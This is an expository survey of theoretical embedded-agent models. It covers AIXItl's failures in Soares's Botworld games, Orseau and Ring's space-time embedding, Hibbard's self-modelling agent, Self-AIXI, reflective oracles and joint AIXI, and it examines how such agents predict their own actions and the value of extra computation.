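The Precommitment game takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can inspect the registers that hold each other's programs and data. A robot called Rob starts in the left cell with an item worth $1. Another robot, Omega, is in the right cell with an item worth $100 and a shield that prevents Rob from taking the item by force. Rob's score is the value of the items held by robots in the left cell after five steps.

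Omega will trade its $100 for Rob's $1, but only if Rob is already committed to the trade. It can't simulate a program as large as AIXItl, so it checks only Rob's first eight registers. They must contain a command to drop the item, a program that will carry out this command at the next step, and loops that keep Rob from doing anything else in the meantime. Omega may reject a robot that would have kept its promise, but no robot can deceive it. Rob wins as follows:

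1. Rob moves to the right cell.
2. Rob writes the required contents into its eight registers.
3. Omega finds them in order and drops its $100, while Rob's registers make it drop its $1.
4. Rob picks up the $100.
5. Rob returns to the left cell.

A short program with these moves written into it scores 100. AIXItl can never do so, however large its limits and however often it replays the game, and can at best keep its $1. It can write commands such as "move right" or "drop the item" into Rob's output register, but its own program occupies the registers that Omega inspects, and none of its actions can change those registers.

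AIXItl can even run the winning program as one of its candidates and copy all its actions. This doesn't help, because Omega checks the registers, which contain AIXItl rather than the candidate.

### The HeatingUp game

In the HeatingUp game, nobody needs to read any code. Rob can cooperate with Omega or exploit it, and Omega can cooperate or defect. The payoffs are as follows:

| Rob | Omega | Rob's payoff | Omega's payoff |
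|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| Exploits | Cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Either | Defects | 1 | 1 |

Working out how to exploit Omega takes Rob a lot of computation, which produces heat. Omega measures Rob's temperature and defects if Rob heats up. Rob's best response is to avoid heavy computation and cooperate, which earns Rob 2 per round.

AIXItl runs all its candidate programs at every step, even if it has already decided to cooperate. Rob is therefore always hot, Omega always defects, and AIXItl earns 1 per round. Over 100 rounds, it earns 100, while a program that always cooperates and calculates nothing earns 200. AIXItl also cannot learn what is wrong, because its payoff is 1 whatever action it takes.

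AIXItl's optimality theorem does not account for this loss because it ranks programs by a value that depends only on their actions and the resulting percepts. Under the theorem, AIXItl is equivalent to a candidate program whenever both take the same action. But the simple cooperating program performs a few operations, while AIXItl runs every candidate to choose the same action. The heat from this computation is a second output, which AIXItl does not control and the theorem does not include.

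The same omission affects how AIXItl treats its own hardware. AIXItl might learn that radiation sometimes changes bits in a nearby computer, even the one that runs it. But its formula assumes that it will keep choosing the actions whatever happens to that computer, so it has no direct reason to protect the computer. It would do so only if, in its experience, the damage happened to coincide with lower rewards.

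### Replies to the two games

The most constructive reply is to let AIXItl program the robot from inside a virtual machine, which is software that imitates a separate computer. It works in a cycle:

1. The virtual machine gives AIXItl the robot's complete present state as its observation.
2. AIXItl outputs a new program for the robot as its action.
3. The virtual machine saves a backup of itself and AIXItl, and then installs the new program.
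4. The new program runs to the end and restores the backup.

The designer can keep this safe by using a programming language in which every program terminates and none can reach the backup. AIXItl remains unchanged, but its actions now include rewriting the registers. In the Precommitment game, it could learn to install what Omega requires and keep the backup in registers that Omega doesn't check.

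The same method could help in the HeatingUp game. AIXItl could install a simple program that cooperates for 1,000 rounds before restoring the backup. If only the planning round is hot, AIXItl earns 1 + 1,000 × 2 = 2,001 over 1,001 rounds, instead of 1,001.

So a physical AIXItl need not keep its initial registers. But it still doesn't model the possibility of its own death, and it has no control over the backup. The method fails if Omega also requires the backup registers to be empty, or if something damages the backup while the new program is running. A designer who foresees the problem can add another storage location, but the solution then comes from the designer's knowledge of the environment.

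Connecting AIXItl's output directly to its own code, without a backup, would be riskier. After its first rewrite, the agent would no longer be AIXItl, so the theorems about AIXItl would not cover it. An agent that starts out knowing nothing about its environment would probably replace itself with something useless before it learned to avoid this.

Another objection is that for any agent, one can design an environment that punishes it, as Orseau and Ring proved. Soares accepts this but points out that his games don't target AIXItl. The Precommitment game rewards any robot that can arrange its registers, and the HeatingUp game rewards any robot that can stop calculating. People might fail at both, since they can't rewrite their brains at will or stop them from producing heat. But a theory of ideal agents should explain how an agent with these abilities would use them.

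Omega's rule in the HeatingUp game is also open to question. If Rob is hot in every round, Omega can no longer tell from Rob's temperature whether Rob plans to exploit it. Omega earns 1 by defecting and an average of 2p by cooperating, where p is the probability that Rob cooperates, so cooperating is better whenever p exceeds 1/2. An Omega that noticed this could drop its rule, and AIXItl's constant heat would then do no harm. Soares's Omega is committed to the rule, so the game shows that computation can hurt an agent, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

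Hutter never intended the theorem to cover such environments. It applies when the agent and the environment affect each other only through actions and percepts, and both games break this condition. Soares doesn't dispute the theorem. He concludes that a physically built AIXItl loses the guarantee, so better approximations of AIXI would not by themselves solve the problem of designing a physical agent. An AIXItl that stayed outside Botworld and only advised on which program to install in Rob could recommend the winning one. It would then be in the position of Orseau and Ring's designer, who makes the choice before the agent enters its environment.

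A more technical defence is that AIXI can consider environments that, after a certain step, ignore its actions and respond to another program's instead. This would let it represent its own replacement, at least by a computable successor. However, before its first rewrite, AIXI would have to consider the right environment likely without having observed what a rewrite does. If it finds out by trying, a single mistake could be permanent.

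### Does space-time embedding assume enough?

Space-time embedding avoids these failures by definition. Heat, readable registers and damaged backups are events in the environment, so the value of a first program includes their consequences. A program that overheats in the HeatingUp game has a lower value than one that doesn't.

The definition achieves this by making almost everything depend on ρ, the probability of each possible next program. If ρ describes a world where nothing interferes with the agent and every step lasts for t operations, the definition gives essentially the same answers as the earlier one with fixed limits. The definition favours neither this world nor one that erases every program at the second step, in which all first programs are equally good.

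In 2014, Hibbard praised the framework for expressing any way of embedding an agent, but objected that it doesn't show how to calculate ρ. AIXI learns about its environment from percepts, but Orseau and Ring's final formula has no percepts and so no procedure for learning ρ. They acknowledge that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", meaning the universe we live in. They also concede that the framework may be a step backwards for AI systems with narrow tasks, because it hides the exchange of actions and observations that makes such agents easy to reason about.

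Wyeth and Hutter reached a similar judgement in 2025. They agree that space-time embedding seems to capture all the problems an agent faces as part of its environment, but they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. They see more promise in reflective AIXI, which can reason about agents like itself but still has unlimited computation.

This criticism seems right if a theory of intelligence should help someone design an agent. The definition can show that another theory leaves something out, as it does with AIXItl, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to build without more facts about the world. Orseau and Ring suggest one such fact, that our universe allows intelligent patterns to persist for a long time, partly because skulls protect them.

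Lewandowski and colleagues assume, more precisely, that the environment can simulate any algorithm and that each small region changes according to the same local rule, as in the Game of Life. There, a cell's state after one step depends on a 3 × 3 square of cells, and after two steps on a 5 × 5 square. An agent is a finite region of such an environment. Its capacity cannot exceed what its cells can hold, so there are always some sequences of inputs and outputs that it can't produce. Because the agent's size already limits its capacity, nobody has to set a value for l.

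They also prove that the ordinary separation between agent and environment returns if, over some number of steps, the only outside cells that affect the agent's interior are its input cells. The agent can then be described as an ordinary policy interacting with an environment it only partly observes. The boundary still does not protect the agent. A glider that arrives through the input cells counts as an observation, but the same local rule that lets the agent learn from the glider also lets the glider destroy the agent's program.

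## Agents that predict their own actions and computing power

A space-time embedded agent may be able to buy a faster processor, but it first has to work out what the processor is worth. An agent with limited computation can't do this by simulating its upgraded self because, as Hibbard points out, the environment doesn't pause while the simulation runs. Several theoretical agents instead learn from their own history what they are likely to do or achieve.

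### Hibbard's self-modelling agent

Hibbard begins with an agent that plans much as AIXI does, but uses finite programs and only the most probable model of its environment. The computation needed to find that model grows exponentially with the length of the history, and comparing possible futures also requires a lot of computation, so a limited agent has to approximate both. More computing power would improve the approximations, which gives the agent a reason to acquire it, but the agent cannot calculate how valuable the improvement would be.

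In 2014, Hibbard proposed replacing the comparison of futures with a record of results. At step t, the agent looks back at each past action aᵢ and calculates the value it has obtained since:

value(aᵢ) = (uᵢ + γuᵢ₊₁ + … + γ^(t−i)uₜ) / (1 − γ^(t−i+1)).

Here uᵢ is the utility at step i and γ is the discount factor. The division scales the sum up to the value of an endless future of the same quality. For example, with γ = 0.9 and a utility of 0.5 at each of three steps, the sum is 1.355. Dividing by 0.271 gives 5, which is also the value of receiving 0.5 at every step forever.

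The agent then chooses its next action as follows:

1. It adds the values to its history, as if they were further observations.
2. It looks for the program q that best explains this extended history h′, by maximising P(h′ | q) · 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length in bits.
3. For each possible next action a, it uses q to predict the value that it will later record:

   v(a) = Σ r · P(value(a) = r | h′, a),

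   where the sum runs over the possible values r.
4. It takes the action with the highest v(a).

The agent looks only one action ahead and assumes nothing about the program it will run later. If buying processors has led to higher values in the past, q can include that pattern, whatever the processors changed inside the agent.

Suppose the agent has doubled its computing power twice, and its recorded values were 4 before the first upgrade, 5 after it and 5.8 after the second. The second gain was 0.8 times the first. A short program that continues this pattern predicts a value of 6.44 after a third upgrade, so the agent should buy the upgrade if paying for it would reduce its value by less than 0.64.

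If the designers define utility in terms of the agent's learned model of the world, the definition becomes circular. The recorded values depend on the utility function, which depends on the model, which depends on the recorded values. Hibbard avoids this by calculating utility with the model from an earlier step.

### Where extrapolation can fail

Hibbard's example is chess. Diogo Ferreira found an approximate relation between how many moves ahead a chess program searches and its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. One can use such a relation to predict an improved program's strength before building it.

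Utility doesn't rise steadily even when playing strength does. Suppose each extra level of search adds 80 Elo points, and utility is the average score against an opponent who starts out equally strong. The first extra level raises the score from 50% to 61%, while the sixth raises it only from 91% to 94%. Each level also takes several times as much computation as the one before. An agent that extrapolated from its first upgrade would overestimate the gain from its sixth and use far too much computation to get it.

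Chess is also an unusually easy case. The program stays the same apart from its search depth, it can play thousands of games at each depth, and it can collect data before any upgrade by playing some games at reduced depth. An agent that considers rewriting its whole method of planning may have no comparable past case. In the example with three values, another short program might fit the record equally well and predict that the gains stop because memory has become the limiting factor.

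Recent records can also mislead the agent. Suppose an upgrade gives utility 0 for one step and then raises utility from 0.5 to 0.9 per step. With γ = 0.9, the agent records a value for the upgrade of 0 after one step, 4.3 after two and 5.7 after three, which is the first value above the 5 it would have had without upgrading. The recorded value eventually approaches the true value of 8.1, but an agent that relied on its latest entries might reject a second upgrade too early.

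AIQI, the agent by Kim and Lee that predicts its own future reward, avoids this error by waiting a fixed number of steps, H, before it records what an action earned. For γ = 0.9 and a permitted shortfall of 10% of the maximum value, their theorem requires H to be at least 66. The proof also requires each of AIQI's predictors to learn from only one action in every 104 or more, and the agent to explore at random in at most one step in 1,000.

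Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI can fail to become even approximately optimal if a different policy produced the history, even though another agent could learn to act optimally from the same history. This happens because AIQI learns what each action was worth when the other policy chose the actions that followed. An agent considering an upgrade may have the same problem if it has only records of its weaker self. Extra memory may not have helped it in the past because its old program couldn't use it, and the records don't show what a better program would have done.

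### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans from scratch after every percept. Practical systems such as MuZero, which learned to play chess and Go, save some of this work by training a network to predict the moves that their search will find. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea with Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own actions and uses those predictions to replace most of AIXI's search.

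It has two sets of beliefs. The mixture ξ covers possible environments, as in AIXI. A second mixture, ζ, covers policies that the agent might be following:

ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) · π(a | h).

Here ω(π | h) is the weight of policy π after history h. Whenever the agent acts, it raises the weights of the policies that predicted the action and lowers the others. It then chooses

action = arg max Q(h, a),

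where Q(h, a) is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a now and ζ chooses all later actions. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one has a single maximum, at the present step.

The agent improves because it chooses an action that it estimates to be at least as good as following ζ. The action then enters the history, and ζ learns to predict it. The next estimate of Q is therefore based on slightly better future behaviour, which may reveal a further improvement.

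Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected value approaches AIXI's as it interacts with any environment in its class. Once ζ predicts the agent well, changing a single action can bring almost no gain. If the possible gain from one change is below β, the total shortfall is below

β / (1 − γ(1 + α)).

With γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and β = 0.001, this is about 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem needs two assumptions:

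- The agent's own policy must be among the policies that ζ covers.
- The agent must be "sensible off-policy". Roughly, its expected shortfall after actions it doesn't take may be at most 1 + α times its shortfall after those it does take, and 1 + α must be less than 1/γ. With γ = 0.9, it can be at most about 11% larger.

These results concern value as judged by ξ. Catt and colleagues also assume that ξ comes to predict correctly what would happen if AIXI took over, which lets them show that Self-AIXI does as well as AIXI in the true environment too. They tested a computable approximation of Self-AIXI against an approximation of AIXI, and the Self-AIXI version did better in three environments and equally well in two.

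### Can the agent trust its later actions?

The second assumption is hard to justify. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that it "essentially assumes the conclusion". His example is an agent that wants to reach another island. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.6 and drowning is worth 0. AIXI plans to jump in and then swim, so it jumps. Self-AIXI has to predict what it will do in the water. If ζ gives equal weight to a policy that swims 90% of the time and one that swims 10% of the time, the agent estimates that jumping is worth 0.5, so it stays. It would certainly swim once in the water, because swimming is the better action there, but it never finds this out.

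After jumping just once and seeing itself swim, the agent would give the two policies weights of 0.9 and 0.1. It would then expect to swim next time with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so it would jump whenever it wanted to cross.

Kim and Lee use this remedy, adding occasional random actions to Self-AIXI. They prove that the agent becomes ε-optimal without the off-policy assumption, but they still make the first assumption. ε also cannot shrink to zero while the random actions continue. The guarantee covers only what the agent can still achieve given its history, so an agent that drowns while exploring satisfies it, because no policy could do better from then on.

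Predicting one's own actions does have an advantage over planning them. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. Suppose cleaning a room is worth 10, but in 30% of cases the robot malfunctions and causes damage worth −50. A robot that assumes it will carry out its plan values entering at 10 and keeps going back in. One that has learned to predict its own behaviour values entering at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8 and stays outside. Wyeth suspects a trade-off, because doubt about carrying out a plan protects the robot but also stops the swimmer from leaving the island.

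### Reflective oracles

Self-AIXI's first assumption, that ζ covers the agent's own policy, runs into the problem of self-reference. As Genewein and colleagues note, AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself incomputable, so it can't consider an environment that contains an AIXI agent. Adding more powerful programs to the class doesn't necessarily help, because an agent that plans over the larger class may lie outside it too.

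A simple program shows the difficulty. It asks a predictor what it is about to output and then does the opposite, so no definite prediction can be right. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around this in 2015 with the reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program submits to it. A question to a reflective oracle consists of a program T, an input x and a number p, and asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with a probability above p. T may make random choices and may consult the same oracle. The rules are:

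- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If it is below p, the oracle answers no.
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Suppose T asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes and T would never output 1. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no and T would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 1/2. The oracle then answers by tossing a fair coin, and T outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's rules.

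A program can find any such probability by asking the oracle questions that each halve the range in which it must lie. Ten questions narrow the range to a width of about a thousandth, without running T. If T has some chance of never producing an output, the oracle distributes the missing probability among the possible outputs.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that programs with access to a reflective oracle form a class containing every computable policy, as well as policies that are optimal given beliefs about the whole class. The class includes a policy for Self-AIXI itself, which satisfies the first assumption. They don't address the second assumption.

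Reflective AIXI, which Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor proposed in 2015, is AIXI with this larger class of environments, and it can learn about agents as capable as itself. In the game of matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If each player tried to simulate the other, neither simulation would finish. With a shared reflective oracle, both can form consistent predictions. If they know the rules and care mainly about the next round, they end up choosing heads about half the time.

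There is also a limit computable reflective oracle, meaning that some program produces guesses at its answers that eventually become right. An agent that uses this oracle is limit computable too. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a better result than any shown for AIXI itself. It is possible partly because reflective AIXI can choose at random between equally good actions, so ties no longer cause a problem.

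All the programs must use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for separate players in the real world. This requirement is more plausible for a single agent that predicts itself.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

A more direct way to make AIXI treat itself as part of the world is to give it one universal distribution over the whole history, including its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs that need no explanation, while joint AIXI treats them as evidence about the world. Suppose two theories of the world have equal weight, and the first gives a probability of 0.9 that the agent will go left, while the second gives 0.3. If the agent goes left, joint AIXI raises the first theory's weight to 0.75, whereas ordinary AIXI leaves the weights unchanged until the next percept.

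Wyeth and Hutter test whether this agent can learn a very simple environment. At each step, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number back as its reward. AIXI's mixture learns this rule whatever the agent does, because the probability it gives to the whole sequence of rewards never falls below a fixed positive number. For joint AIXI, they prove that this probability falls to 0 for some sequence of actions. The agent then keeps making imperfect predictions of the reward, even though the reward only copies its last action. If it gave the correct reward a probability of only 0.9 at 100 different steps, those steps alone would reduce the sequence's probability to about 0.003%.

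The cause is that universal distributions assign some probability to the history ending. For certain sequences, this probability doesn't shrink to zero, even though the history continues. Normalisation removes it by rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If the agent gives 0.6 to the correct reward, 0.01 to the wrong one and 0.39 to neither, normalisation raises the correct reward's probability to 0.6/0.61, or about 98%. With normalisation, joint AIXI's predictions approach certainty in every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. It is an open question whether anything similar holds for environments with random percepts, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

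The failure may never occur in practice. In the proof, an adversary chooses the harmful sequence of actions, which is incomputable. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions, and nobody knows whether it would ever choose such a sequence. A reflective oracle removes the difficulty, because the agent's actions then come from a program in the class it considers. Wyeth's version with an oracle, self-reflective AIXI, is the agent that can learn about the irradiated rooms. He also tried to prove that it behaves close to optimally if it trusts itself enough at the start, but has since marked the proof as broken.

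*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, from November 2025, extends this approach to groups of agents. Each agent has beliefs about "universes", which include the agent and its surroundings. The prior gives more weight to universes with short descriptions, and similar agents take fewer bits to describe. Two unrelated programs of 1,000 bits each take about 2,000 bits, whereas two copies of the same program take little more than 1,000. An agent with this prior therefore expects from the start that others may resemble it.

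An agent that predicts its own actions can treat its choice as evidence about another agent's choice, which can change what it does. Suppose two agents each earn 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and the other agent 0. If an agent believes that the other will make the same choice as it does with probability s, cooperating is worth 2s and defecting is worth s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s, so it cooperates if s is above 3/4. Standard game theory recommends defecting for any s, since one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. The paper defends cooperating when s is high enough. It proves that its agents converge to responding almost optimally to their own beliefs, including beliefs about how likely others are to choose as they do. It uses reflective oracles to ensure that those beliefs can include the truth.

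### Which of these agents have limited computation?

Most of these models reduce or rearrange the agent's computation without setting a limit on it. Self-AIXI calculates only one maximum, but in its direct form it evaluates every policy in every environment. A reflective oracle answers each question immediately, however much computation the answer would normally take.

| Agent | What it predicts | Limit on computation per step |
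|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's self-modelling agent | The value it will record after an action | Always finite, but grows exponentially with the history |
| AIQI | Its reward over the next H steps | None in the theorem |
| Self-AIXI | Percepts and its own actions, separately | None |
| Reflective AIXI | Percepts, including the effects of similar agents | None |
| Joint AIXI | Percepts and its own actions, together | None |
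| Embedded universal agents (2025) | Universes that contain the agent | None |
| Lewandowski and colleagues' agent | Its own inputs and outputs | Set by its size |

Hibbard's agent is the only one in the first six rows designed to value extra computing power. But it has to find the best program for its history, and an exact search soon takes longer than any fixed time limit allows. A real version would have to approximate the model it uses to estimate the value of better approximations.

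The question of how an agent predicts its own computing power hardly arises for agents with unlimited computation. Wyeth and Hutter call unlimited computation the main limitation of reflective AIXI and say it is unclear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement, in which each improved version helps to create the next. Wyeth has become sceptical that AIXI's theory can deal directly with limited computation, since AIXI would never need a calculator or a notepad. He considered letting an AIXI-like agent send a few bits of advice to an agent with limited computation, but concluded that the adviser would be too powerful for the arrangement to reveal much.

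*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a way to measure what computation is worth to a limited agent. It uses the length of the shortest additional input that would let the agent, from its present state, reach a required level of performance within a given budget of work. If an agent must open a lock with 8,000 possible codes and can try only 1,000, it needs about 3 bits of advice to tell it which eighth of the codes to try. If it can try all 8,000, it needs no advice. Here, each doubling of the budget replaces one bit of advice, but in other tasks extra computation may replace much more advice or almost none.

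### Learning within a fixed capacity

Lewandowski and colleagues study an agent whose capacity is limited because it occupies a finite part of its environment. Instead of external reward, their agent seeks interactivity. If K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest one that does so when given y, then

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour).

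Behaviour here means the sequence of the agent's inputs and outputs over some number of steps. An agent that outputs only zeros has an interactivity near 0 because its future behaviour is simple. An agent that outputs 1,000 random bits also scores near 0 because its past doesn't help to predict them. A high score requires future behaviour that is complex on its own but easy to describe given the agent's past. An agent's highest possible score depends on its capacity.

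This definition alone doesn't force the agent to keep learning. An agent could store a random string of 1,000 bits and repeat it forever. After the first round, the next 1,000 bits would still be complex on their own but almost trivial given the past, so the agent would score close to 1,000 without learning anything new.

The claim that a limited agent must keep adapting depends on a second, computable version of interactivity. It compares two copies of the agent's predictor over the same future steps, a frozen copy that stops learning now and a copy that continues to learn. Interactivity is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. If the frozen copy's errors are 1, 2 and 3 and the learning copy's are 1, 1 and 1, interactivity is 14 − 3 = 11.

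If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is 0. If the agent's way of choosing actions stops changing, the predictor may eventually learn everything about it, and the score can fall to 0 too. The agent therefore has to keep finding behaviour that it can't yet predict but will soon learn to. A repeated string no longer helps once the predictor has learned it.

Lewandowski and colleagues tested this in a setting with no external world, where the agent observes only its own actions. A linear predictor learned to forecast the discounted sum of those actions. A deeper network chose the actions and trained on simulated futures to increase interactivity. The researchers compared an ordinary network with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, to a purely linear one.

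The ReLU network failed to sustain its interactivity, and its actions showed no predictable pattern. The linear network sustained its interactivity, and its actions formed a slowly changing wave. A fixed linear rule could predict this wave for a short time, but predicting it in the long run required a changing rule. Making the linear network wider helped slightly, while making it deeper helped a lot.

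The effect of depth is surprising because a stack of linear layers can only compute a linear function, however many layers it has. The extra layers must therefore have helped by changing how the network learned. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent that can sustain high interactivity can also learn other goals, including earning reward. Their experiment cannot test this because it has no external environment.
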